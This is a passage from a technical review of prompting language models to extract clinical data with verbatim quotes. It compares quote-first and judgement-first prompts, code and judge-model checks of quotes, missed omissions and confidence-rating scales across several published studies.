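| | Gemini | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.819 |
| Evidence Inference | GPT-4 | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| | Gemini | 0.767 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| SciFact | GPT-4 | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| | Gemini | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| MultiRC | GPT-4 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.861 |
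| | Gemini | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| WikiAttack | GPT-4 | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.743 |
| | Gemini | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.690 |

On the two medical datasets at the top, quoting first scored 5.0 and 7.9 points higher than not quoting with GPT-4, and 3.2 and 6.4 points higher with Gemini. On the other three, the effect was small or negative. Elbakian and Carton suggest that quoting helps more with longer documents, which fits Anthropic's advice to extract quotes when the input is long.

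The gains are smaller than they appear. The counts in the paper show that the accuracies for quoting first exclude every item for which the model failed to return a valid quote. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 failed on 40% of items, so its accuracy of 0.888 is 159 right answers out of 179, rather than out of all 300. Its accuracy on all 300 would have been 0.53 if every missing answer had been wrong and 0.93 if every one had been right. Gemini failed on a quarter of that dataset. The comparison is fair for Gemini on HealthFC, where only one item was excluded, and the gain is 3.2 points, or about ten questions. But the baseline prompt included worked examples, which had lowered Gemini's score. With neither examples nor quotes, Gemini scored 0.803, which reduces the gain to about five questions in 300.

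All these experiments gave the model the source text. Asking for evidence has very different results when the model has to supply the source from memory. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions and cite the literature in one of seven formats. A small model trained for the task then compared each claim with the abstract of the cited article. In the five ordinary reference styles, between 43% and 56% of claims had no support in the article they cited, even after excluding citations that matched no article. When the prompt asked for PubMed identification numbers, every number belonged to a real article, but 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's had no support in the article cited.

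These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a claim may have support in the full text but not in the abstract. The experiment also has no condition without citations, so it can't show whether asking for them made the answers better or worse. It does show how much the form of the request matters. Almost any number of the right length is a valid PubMed number, so a model can supply one without recalling the article. Asking for a sentence number from a patient note has the same weakness, although the note is at least in the model's input.

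### Separating the quote from the warning

Prompts that require quotes usually also contain a warning, such as an instruction to report only what the text states, and a warning can have a large effect by itself. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted made-up details in clinical prompts to see whether models would elaborate on them. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), describes 300 invented cases, each with one false laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Across six models, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination cut the share of outputs that elaborated on the false detail from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the share fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes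 a model pick its most probable words, made no significant difference.

A quote requirement would do little against this kind of error, because the false detail is in the text. The model could quote the made-up test word for word and then explain what its result means. A drop of 22 points is also much larger than any effect of quoting in the studies above, so if a builder adds a quote requirement and a warning together and finds fewer hallucinations, the warning may be the cause.

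The warning can also do harm. In one experiment, open models read 450 patient messages and decided whether each contained a safety hazard, such as a symptom that calls for an ambulance. The basic prompt asked for the decision first, then the findings behind it, each with an exact quote. A second prompt added only a warning to report nothing the message does not explicitly state and to give an exact quote for every finding. With the warning, the share of hazards caught fell from 85.7% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 84.3% to 79.0% for Qwen3-32B, and stayed at 46.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate of findings with no basis in the message changed little, from 9.5% to 7.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 8.8% to 9.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 8.2% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

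A third version kept the warning but made the model list and quote every symptom, drug and item of medical history before it decided. This reduced the unfounded findings to between 1.8% and 4.9% in the four models tested. Its effect on the decision varied. Llama now caught 66.3% of hazards, and DeepSeek-R1-70B caught 92.0%, up from 85.3% with the basic prompt. Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B, at 63.3%, remained far below its result with the basic prompt. This version also told the model to rate the severity of each symptom, so the improvements cannot all be attributed to quoting. On a separate set of real messages, the share of hazards Llama caught rose from 4.9% to 40.0%, but the share of harmless messages it correctly passed fell from 97.9% to 81.0%.

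The lost detections matter more in triage, where a hazard that the model does not report is missed, than in a system like Vera Zúñiga's. That system asks the clinician about unknown inputs, so a cautious model mostly leads to some extra questions.

### Quote first or judgement first

Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, rely on steering in a system that checks claims against web pages. They have the model write the evidence, then rate every possible verdict, and then give its verdict. They expect this order to make the verdict more reliable.

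Elbakian and Carton mostly found the opposite. With GPT-4, judging first was more accurate than quoting first on four of the five datasets, by 3.6 to 5.2 points, and the difference was significant on HealthFC, SciFact and MultiRC. Quoting first was more accurate only on Evidence Inference, by 1.8 points. With Gemini, no difference was significant. They conclude that order does not matter overall, but that fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-4 results.

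Worse results from quoting first are consistent with the quotes steering the judgement, because a badly chosen passage should steer it wrong. GPT-4 often chose different passages from the annotators. On HealthFC, its quotes overlapped with theirs by only 0.37 on the F1 scale (0 is no overlap, 1 is complete) even when its answer was right. A model may also judge better when it answers from the whole document than when it first picks out two or three sentences. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the missing items may differ between the two orders.

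In an earlier study on hospital records, *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect, but they compared a single prompt with a pair of prompts. They wanted to help radiologists by searching a patient's notes for evidence of a suspected diagnosis. For privacy reasons they used two models that the hospital could run itself, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, both far weaker than current ones. The single prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation. On 40 notes paired with a condition the patient did not have, Flan-T5 answered "no" only 7.5% of the time and Mistral 27.9%. In the pair, the first prompt asked only for yes or no, and the second asked for the evidence if the answer had been yes. With this version, both models answered "no" for all 40 notes.

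The single prompt had the model answer before explaining, so the evidence could not have influenced the answer by coming first. The more likely cause is the request for an explanation, since asking for reasons suggests that there are some. The right answer was "no" for all 40 notes, so a model that always answered "no" would have done just as well, and the test cannot show how many real diagnoses the split prompts would miss.

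Newer models seem to react differently when they are explicitly allowed to abstain. In Windisch and colleagues' study, asking for a quote made them abstain slightly more often. A builder can easily check for the older problem by running the prompt on documents that do not mention the item and counting how often the model reports finding it. If it often does, asking in two steps requires a second call only for the positive answers.

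Splitting the task did not stop Ahsan and colleagues' models from inventing evidence. When the models answered yes and gave evidence, radiologists found that it was missing from the note in 9.4% of cases for Flan-T5 and 4.9% for Mistral. Some of the inventions were dangerously plausible. When asked about demyelination (damage to the insulation around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 reported numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, a typical symptom that the patient's notes never mentioned. Mistral invented one patient's history of the condition that the radiologist was asking about. Because the models summarised the evidence in their own words, code could not have caught these inventions by searching the notes for a quote.

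Ahsan and colleagues also scored each piece of evidence by the probability the model had assigned to its own wording, adjusted for length. This score separated real from invented evidence with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a strong result, but the radiologists judged only about 320 pieces of evidence from the two models together, and few of those were invented. The score also comes from the model's internal probabilities rather than a self-rating.

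Judging first may also produce worse quotes. *SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues, 2025), an entry in a competition on patient records, compared several ways of selecting the sentences that an answer needs. When Gemini 1.5 Flash cited sentences while writing the answer, it scored an F1 of 0.562 against the annotators' selection. When one instance of the model wrote the answer without citations and a second then looked for support, the score fell to 0.469. Listing the sentences without writing an answer scored about the same as citing while writing, at 0.568, or 0.598 with a worked example. The development set was small, and Nagy and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were better. But for a reviewer who has to check a judgement against its quote, which sentences the model quotes matters as much as whether it quotes them before or after judging.

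### Quotes chosen to fit the answer

When the judgement comes first, as in GopherCite, the model selects a quote to support an answer it has already written. Suppose it has written "yes" for pulmonary embolism in the invented note. If the prompt then asks for supporting text, the model is very likely to quote "Pulmonary embolism suspected on arrival", because that sentence fits "yes" best. "CT angiogram showed no embolism" is just as easy to copy, but it doesn't support the answer. The output is then a wrong judgement with a genuine quote that appears to justify it.

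A training experiment by Nayakanti and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on verdicts alone, without quotes or explanations, and then asked it for quotes. On statements that the contract addressed, the share of cases in which every quote matched the contract rose from 59.7% to 72.9%, and overlap with the passages that people had marked as evidence rose from 0.493 to 0.564. They suggest that the model could already find quotes and that training mainly improved the verdicts it was finding them for. They also trained a version on examples that included reasoning and quotes with the correct verdict. Qwen3.5-9B itself had written about four fifths of these examples, and Gemma-4-31B the rest. This version's quotes were about as good, but only 79.7% of its verdicts were accurate, against 89.6% for the version trained on verdicts alone. The two versions were not trained on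 exactly the same examples, and each was trained only once, so the gap may not be this large elsewhere.

Even when the prompt asks for the quote first, the model has processed the whole note before it writes the quote. It may already be likely to answer "yes", in which case it will tend to pick a passage that supports that answer. Readers cannot tell from the output whether the passage led to the judgement or was chosen to fit it.

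This may matter less for an audit than it seems. Elbakian and Carton accept that prompted quotes offer no assurance of internal faithfulness, which means that a quote reveals how the model reached its answer. They can still measure external faithfulness, which means that a bad quote is a sign of a bad answer. On SciFact, 84% of what GPT-4 quoted agreed with the annotators' passages when its answer was right, compared with 12% when it was wrong. The models more often went wrong by adding misleading passages than by missing the important ones. On HealthFC, however, a poor quote gave little warning of a wrong answer, because the overlap was low for both right answers (0.37) and wrong ones (0.29), and the difference was not significant.

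Elbakian and Carton also ran something close to the sharper test of steering, in which the experimenter chooses the passage instead of the model. They put passages that people had marked into the prompt, next to the full document. On HealthFC, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 0.947, from 0.783 when it chose its own quotes first, and Gemini's rose from 0.819 to 0.857. When they instead removed the marked passages from the documents, accuracy fell to 0.677 for GPT-4 and 0.687 for Gemini. So a well-chosen passage improves the judgement, and the weak point is the model's choice of passage. The experiment can't show how much a misleading passage would sway the model, because Elbakian and Carton supplied only good ones. In some datasets, the presence of a marked passage is also a clue to the answer, as in WikiAttack, where annotators marked passages only in comments that were attacks.

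The evidence-first prompt in the running example tells the model to answer "using only that passage", and this restriction can reduce accuracy. When Elbakian and Carton supplied the marked passages without the rest of the document, GPT-4's accuracy on HealthFC was 0.850, almost ten points lower than with the document. It also fell by 4.0 points on SciFact and 6.0 on MultiRC, but rose by 1.3 on Evidence Inference. People had chosen these passages carefully, and the instruction to ignore everything else probably lowers accuracy more when the model chooses its own. In the invented note, this instruction leads the model to a wrong answer about the embolism when its quote stops too early.

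A safer prompt might ask for the passages relevant to the field, including any that conflict, and let the model base its judgement on the whole note. None of these studies compared this wording with a request for supporting text alone, but quoting only one side would at least no longer satisfy the prompt.

### Models that reason before they answer

The order of two fields should matter less when the model has already reasoned about the note before it writes either of them. With the reasoning included, the evidence-first version becomes:

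P(reasoning, evidence, answer | question, *c*) = P(reasoning | question, *c*) × P(evidence | reasoning, question, *c*) × P(answer | evidence, reasoning, question, *c*)

If the reasoning ends with "so the embolism field should be no", the probability that the model then answers "no" is close to 1, whatever it quotes in between. Swapping the order of the quote and the answer then changes almost nothing, because both only report a decision already made in the reasoning. If the reasoning stops short of a conclusion, the quote could still change the answer.

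*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared the accuracy of models that wrote a justification before their verdict with that of the same models giving the verdict first. It tested three models of about eight billion parameters on the fact-checking benchmark that Ullrich and colleagues used, but the models wrote the justification in their own words instead of giving a quote. Accuracy was higher with the justification first for Llama 3.1 (72.5% against 69.7%) and LLaDA-8B (89.0% against 86.2%), but slightly lower for Qwen3-8B (88.0% against 89.5%).

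LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, so it is possible to see when each part of the output takes shape. LLaDA settled the verdict in the first few steps, well before it had finished the justification, whichever the prompt asked for first. The paper attributes this to the task, because deciding whether a claim is true or false on the given evidence takes little deliberation. Many clinical fields are at least as simple. A model can tell whether a note records chest pain by reading one sentence, and is unlikely to need a written justification to do so. The order could matter more for a field that depends on several passages, such as whether a cancer had come back by a certain date.

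LLaDA is a diffusion model, whereas most clinical systems use models that write from left to right, so its early verdicts only hint at what happens inside those models. None of these experiments tested the effect of a quote's position in the output using clinical notes and a current model that reasons first. Nayakanti and colleagues' quote prompt asked for reasoning before the answer and barely changed accuracy, but they kept the order of the fields the same throughout.

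A builder testing whether quoting first helps one system will need more labelled data than most pilot studies have. Suppose quoting first corrects 4% of fields and spoils another 2%, for a net gain of two points. A paired comparison needs about 1,200 fields with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and more if many of the fields come from the same notes. With 300 fields, the size of Elbakian and Carton's samples, it would usually fail to detect the same gain.

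## Checking that the quote is real and supports the answer

An auditor can test the quote in two steps, whether or not asking for it improves the judgement. The quote check uses ordinary code to search the source for the quoted words. In the support check, a person or a second model decides whether those words are enough to justify the judgement. The quote check should come first because it takes almost no effort, and a quote that fails it, like the invented "long-standing COPD" in Huang and colleagues' example, needs no support check.

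### Finding the words in the source

Before searching, code normalises the note and the quote to remove trivial differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept three kinds of match. In an exact match, every character is the same. In a normalised match, the texts are the same after code converts both to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, collapses runs of spaces, and removes reference numbers, bullets and table markup. In a shortened match, the model may replace words in the middle of the quote with an ellipsis, but the remaining fragments must occur in the source in the same order. Code ignores fragments of fewer than ten characters, and at least two others must remain.

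Zhang and colleagues wrote these rules for published guidelines, and some of them are risky for clinical notes. A leading hyphen in a guideline is a bullet, but some doctors use it as a minus sign, so "-SOB" means no shortness of breath. Shortened matches are even riskier. In the invented note, the quote "CT angiogram showed ... embolism and a right lower lobe pneumonia" would pass even though the ellipsis replaces the word "no", because both fragments are genuine and in order. A builder can avoid this by banning ellipses and letting the model give two separate quotes, as Zhang and colleagues do in a later step of their study.

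Fuzzy matching accepts quotes that are close to the source but not identical, which helps when a model corrects a typo as it copies. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that looks for warning signs of bowel cancer in clinic notes. The system grades each quote from "strong" to "none" with several similarity measures, and treats quotes of five characters or fewer as unusable. Setting the threshold for a match is difficult, because one low enough to accept a corrected typo may also accept a missing "no". For example, one common measure divides twice the number of characters shared in order by the combined length of the two texts. It rates "CT angiogram showed embolism" as a 95% match for "CT angiogram showed no embolism". Approximate matches therefore need a further check for lost negations and changed numbers.

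Quotes fail more often with some models and texts than with others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guidelines exactly, and the rest matched after normalisation. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% matched exactly, another 23.9% matched after normalisation, and 31% still did not match.

Patient records seem to be harder to quote. In *EviGen*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) had models predict outcomes such as death within a year and give five reasons, each with a quote and the number of the note it came from. With about 14,000 tokens of discharge notes in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini got all five quotes and note numbers right for only 24.9% of patients. If the errors were independent, about 76% of the individual quotes would have been right. With children's records averaging 108,000 tokens, the share of patients with all five right fell to 8.9%.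 When a separate component first picked out the most predictive passages and the model saw only those, that share was about 73% on both tasks. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current ones probably copy better, but the improvement is a good reason to give the model only the relevant parts of a long record.

### Real quotes that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that a busy clinician could verify without opening another document. They had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease prevention. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. A model selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all 14 models being compared answered from those sections. The researchers prompted the models for two or three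 short sentences, with a short word-for-word quote after each claim.

A model picked out the sentences in each answer that made a clinical claim. Code then checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quote appeared in the cited section. Finally, a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received only the question, the claim and its quotes, and classified the quotes as supporting all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or as contradicting it.

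| Share of all the model's claims | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Has a word-for-word quote | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| Quote supports at least part of the claim | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Quote supports the whole claim | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| Whole claim supported after a search for missing evidence | 85.1% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

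Nearly all of Opus 5's 658 claims had a genuine quote on the right subject, but the quotes fully justified only 37.1% of the claims. A quote check alone would have given Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 almost identical scores, although GPT-5.4 fully supported twice as large a share of its claims. Haiku often left claims without a citation, and many of its quotes did not match the source.

Of Opus 5's 401 shortfalls, 347 were what Zhang and colleagues call unsupported additions, in which the quote covers only part of the claim. In one, Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote gives the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start. Another 40 shortfalls overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". Nine widened the group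 of patients a recommendation applied to, and five presented an association as a cause.

Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek the sections that Opus 5 had read and had it look for text covering the unsupported part of each claim. Code then checked that the returned text appeared in those sections. DeepSeek found such text for 316 of the 345 claims searched, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. So most of the claims that failed were faithful to the guidelines, and Opus 5 had quoted too little. However, no human checked DeepSeek's results, and the code confirmed only that the quoted words were in the sections.

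Part of the difference between the models comes from claim length. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims ran to 35 words or more, and long claims contain more points to support. But Opus 5 also did worse on claims of similar length. Quotes fully supported 59.3% of its quoted claims under 25 words, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5's quoted claims had matched GPT-5.4's mix of lengths, the share with full support would have risen only from 37.8% to about 45%.

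### How far to trust the judge

A judge model must itself be validated, because every support percentage depends on its verdicts. Two members of Zhang's team labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's answers. The judge agreed with each of them about as much as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.858 and 0.810, compared with 0.853 between the two people).

Both people agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support but thought four or five of the 30 verdicts of partial support should have been full. The judge was therefore slightly too strict, perhaps because it was prompted to give less credit when undecided. If the same proportion of Opus 5's partial verdicts were too strict, about 46% of its claims would have full support rather than 37%. Because the sample included only 30 verdicts of full support, as many as one in ten of the judge's full-support verdicts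 overall could still be wrong.

The share of claims rated as fully supported also depends on the judge. For Opus 5's quoted claims, it was 37.8% with DeepSeek as judge, 38.9% with GPT-5-mini and 29.6% with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4 scored far higher than Opus 5 with every judge, so these scores are more reliable for comparing two systems under the same judge than for estimating how much of a system's output is well supported.

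The wording of the prompt also affects how well quotes support claims. Zhang and colleagues changed a request for "a SHORT verbatim passage" to one for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", and left everything else the same. The share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5, from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.9% to 30.9% for Haiku, while quotes became about 27% longer on average. One older small model, GPT-4.1-mini, got worse. Opus 5's gain is probably nearer 13 points than 17, because two repeat runs with the original prompt had scored about 43%. That is still a large improvement for a small change in wording, and another reason not to ask simply for the shortest quote.

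These results come from answering questions about guidelines, not from extracting data from notes. A guideline answer combines several points in a sentence that the model composes itself, whereas a clinical field usually holds one value. Clinical fields should therefore contain fewer unsupported additions, but these can still occur when a field combines several facts, such as a diagnosis with its date and severity. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of items that a model extracted from hospital discharge summaries, the model recorded "Stents x2" as coronary artery stents, although the text does not specify which vessels the stents were in. Splitting such a field into its parts, each with its own quote, would show which part lacks support.

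Notes are also messier than guidelines. Zhang and colleagues wrote only questions with answers in the guidelines, so their study does not show how models behave when a note contains no answer, as happens with many registry fields.

### Correct judgements without documentary support

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* found that a model's risk-of-bias rating can match a human expert's even when nothing in the document justifies it. The study covers 97 trials from one Cochrane review (a systematic review that follows the Cochrane organisation's methods). Code cuts each trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters and uses a keyword search to find the five that best match the model's answer and explanation. GPT-5 then judges whether those passages support the answer and gives a quote.

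Across GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, the search found support for only 60% to 65% of judgements on average. Yet when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, the models agreed with the human reviewers 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of bias. The gap was clearest in GPT-5's overall ratings, which all fell into the same category as the reviewers' ratings but had a rate of evidence support 37 points lower. Measuring accuracy alone would have revealed no problem with these ratings.

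The search probably explains part of the gap, because the support rate rose when the judge received three passages instead of one, and rose again with five. GPT-5 also judged its own ratings, and no second judge of similar ability checked its verdicts. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 as the judge, it labeled many more items out of scope.

The task itself may explain another part of the gap. Reviewers often rate a trial as doubtful because its report omits something, such as how the researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would get. No passage can directly support a judgement that information is missing. The same problem arises when the answer for a clinical field is "not documented", so an auditor should count those answers separately and not treat an empty quote as a failed check.

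Support also depends on how much the model reasons. With GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, evidence support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and two-category accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%. Reducing reasoning to save money may therefore give reviewers more wrong judgements as well as more unsupported ones.

### Checking extractions from 919,783 notes

Few studies have run such checks at the scale of a real health system. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find diagnoses of substance use disorder in 919,783 US Department of Veterans Affairs notes on 178,467 patients. The model searched each note for 11 categories of substance and returned 622,551 positive extractions, each a short piece of text that was supposed to come from the note.

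Code first checked these short texts against two lists of terms. A valid extraction had to contain at least one term from the first list, which included "disorder", "abuse" and "remiss", and none from the second, which included "denies", "history", "rule out" and "years". Such rules are unreliable on a whole note, where these words may refer to anything, but they work better on a few words selected by a model.

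The second filter tested whether each remaining extraction had a basis in the note. Mahbub and colleagues converted the extraction and every stretch of the note of the same length into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They kept the extraction if the closest stretch was similar enough. This method accepts paraphrases that a check for exact quotes would reject.

Together the two filters removed 14.59% of the positive extractions. The phrase rules removed 81,368 and the embedding test removed only 9,457. The 14.59% is not a hallucination rate, because the rules were deliberately strict and probably discarded some correct diagnoses. For example, "Alcohol use disorder, in remission for three years" would fail because it contains "years". Mahbub and colleagues accepted these losses because they considered a false diagnosis of addiction more harmful than a missed one.

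The filters removed the largest share of positive extractions for rare diagnoses, with 57% removed for inhalants compared with 12% for alcohol. Many of the extractions that failed the embedding test came from nearly empty notes, such as one that read "consult completed", from which the model had extracted disorders in every category. A few blank or one-line notes are therefore worth adding to any set of test documents.

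Embedding similarity is also a limited substitute for a quote check. The risk-of-bias study measured the similarity between each model's explanation and the passages found in the trial report. The median score was 0.49 for supported judgements and 0.46 for the rest, too close to tell the two groups apart. Comparing short extractions with passages of equal length, as Mahbub and colleagues did, should work better, but a test of similar meaning can still easily miss a dropped "no" or an outdated diagnosis. When the prompt asks for exact words, searching for them is stricter and takes less computation.

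Mahbub and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge only the 80,006 notes where the extraction model found a diagnosis that was missing from the hospital's billing codes. The judge read the whole note, marked each extraction as correct or incorrect, and supplied a correction where needed. Measured against the judge's answers, the extraction model had a word-overlap F1 of 0.80. Under exact matching, the score ranged from 0.58 for inhalants to 0.84 for alcohol.

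A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of these notes. For extractions without a matching billing code, the psychologist and the judge agreed 87.67% of the time. Their score on Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement beyond chance when one answer is much more common, was 0.80. On the same 100 notes, the extraction model scored an F1 of 0.82 against the judge's reference and 0.78 against the psychologist's. The judge was therefore a little generous, though the size of the difference is uncertain with one expert and 100 notes. In some cases the judge was stricter than the psychologist. For example, it sometimes rejected amphetamine use disorder because the diagnosis said only "stimulant", although the note named the drug elsewhere.

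The F1 of 0.80 covers only the categories for which the extraction model returned something. It measures the quality of what the model reported, and diagnoses the model missed entirely do not lower it as they would a usual F1.

### Errors that survive the quote check

Every wrong judgement in the next table comes with a real quote. The first three quotes are from the invented note. For the fourth, suppose someone had pasted in a social history from an admission ten years earlier, which included the words "Current smoker, 20 a day".

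| Wrong judgement | Quote | What went wrong | Could a judge tell from the quote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain: yes | "chest pain" | The quote omits "Denies" | No |
| Diabetes: yes | "type 2 diabetes" | The patient's mother has it | No |
| Pulmonary embolism: yes | "Pulmonary embolism suspected on arrival" | The scan later ruled it out | Partly, because suspicion is not a diagnosis |
| Current smoker: yes | "Current smoker, 20 a day" | The text is ten years old | No |

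Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues showed their judges only the quote and the claim or reasoning attached to it. That is the right way to test whether a reader could verify the claim from the quote alone, but for three of these four errors the judge would probably approve the wrong answer. A judge given the whole note would also have the words "Denies" and "Mother" and the scan result, but it might approve a correct answer with an inadequate quote because the real support is elsewhere in the note. A builder who wants both correct answers and useful quotes needs both tests, or at least a judge that assesses the answer and the quote separately.

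Even the whole note may not reveal that text was copied forward from an earlier one. If nothing marks the smoking history as old, a careful human reader would also take it as current. Code could search the patient's earlier notes for the quoted sentence and flag it if the same words appeared years before.

Published examples include all of these problems. *NSIDDx* (2026), a design for a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, lists cases in which denied haemoptysis (coughing up blood) became haemoptysis and an unremarkable family history became hereditary fructose intolerance. Errors about time and family may be harder to prevent than errors about negation. On *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, the medical model MedGemma 27B answered 77% of negation questions correctly in the better of two set-ups, but only 46% of those about past conditions and 40%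 of those about family history. The last two groups contain only 50 and 30 questions, and a keyword test scored the answers. Abbreviations can also be misread. One error found for *Dementia-R1* was reading "GDS" as the Geriatric Depression Scale when the note meant the Global Deterioration Scale. A quote check would have missed this error because the score itself was real.

Hooman and colleagues give the best indication of how common such errors are compared with invented quotes. They had Llama-3.1-8B look for six symptoms and a family history of bowel cancer in 578 notes, which produced 4,033 judgements that a clinician had also made. The same model then checked each positive judgement against the whole note to test whether the note affirms the finding, whether the finding is current and concerns the patient rather than a relative, and whether the quote supports that specific finding. Of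 the 367 judgements that the system flagged, 222 failed these clinical tests, while only 8 had a quote with no basis in the note and another 46 had a weak match. In one case, the model answered "yes" for abdominal pain but correctly quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding.

These counts describe what the checking model objected to, but in 226 of the 367 cases the judgement was the same after review as before. Overall, the process changed 98 judgements to agree with the clinician and 35 to disagree. Precision, the share of positive judgements that were right, rose from 0.764 to 0.849. Most of the improvement was in rectal pain and rectal bleeding, while results for diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss became slightly worse.

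Hooman and colleagues also ran medspaCy with ConText, older and much simpler software that matches medical terms and uses hand-written rules to detect whether a finding is negated, concerns a relative or is in the past. Its precision of 0.846 was nearly as high as the full system's, but it found only 61% of the documented findings, compared with 70% for the full system. A builder could therefore run similar rules on the sentence around each quote and send only the conflicts to a judge model or a person.

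Having the model cite line numbers does not prevent these errors either. In one case from *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the model's line range ended two lines too early and left out a suspected bowel obstruction.

### Why neither check finds omissions

Both checks examine only what the model returned. If the model overlooks the pneumonia in the invented note, there is no quote to search for and no judgement to justify, so the output passes. Such omissions matter more when the prompt makes the model cautious, as the quote requirement did in Windisch and colleagues' study.

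In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that judge models were worse at detecting facts missing from a visit note than facts added or altered. They built 500 pairs of notes from recorded consultations, each with a clean note and a copy in which one fact had been removed, added or altered. They then counted how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy below the clean one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not solve the problem with omissions.

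Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives the model nothing to examine. Doctors may not share this weakness, because they caught planted omissions about as often as other errors in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite. The models caught more omissions, though still fewer than half, when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

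Extraction has an advantage here because the fields already form the list. A second pass can check each blank field with a specific question, such as whether the note mentions smoking at all. Hooman and colleagues' system similarly searches the note for a symptom's name and synonyms before accepting a "no", and checks whether any mention affirms the symptom. This search flagged 189 negative judgements for another look, but the share of documented findings that the system caught stayed at 70%.

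They also re-examined 571 negative judgements that the model had been least certain about. Only 53 of these were real misses, and the second look recovered 5 of them while adding 35 false positives. Some of the remaining misses came from notes that contradicted themselves, for instance by describing a symptom and later reporting that it had resolved. To find out how much a system misses, someone still has to read a sample of whole notes and fill in the fields without seeing its output.

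## Asking for a confidence rating

A confidence rating adds only a few words to the model's reply, whereas a support check requires a person or a second model to check every field. The rating's usefulness depends on how the prompt is written and how the model interprets the question.

### Wording the request

The sample prompt has the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that range. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer general-knowledge questions and maths problems and rate each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and it was right on only 79% of those.

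Shortening the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 helped a little. Dai and Wang measured how much of the information that could separate right answers from wrong ones was kept in the ratings, with 1 meaning all of it. The shorter scale raised this score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini, while a 0–5 scale gave the worst results for every model. But 0–10 did no better than 0–100 for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, and it is hard to see why 0–20 should beat both. A 0–20 scale is a sensible default, though its advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the ratings out, because the models still chose ratings near the top.

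A prompt can also ask for confidence in words. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the confidence range. Three levels may be too few. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by the model's confidence on three verbal levels, and 78.3% with votes weighted by its confidence scores from 0 to 10.

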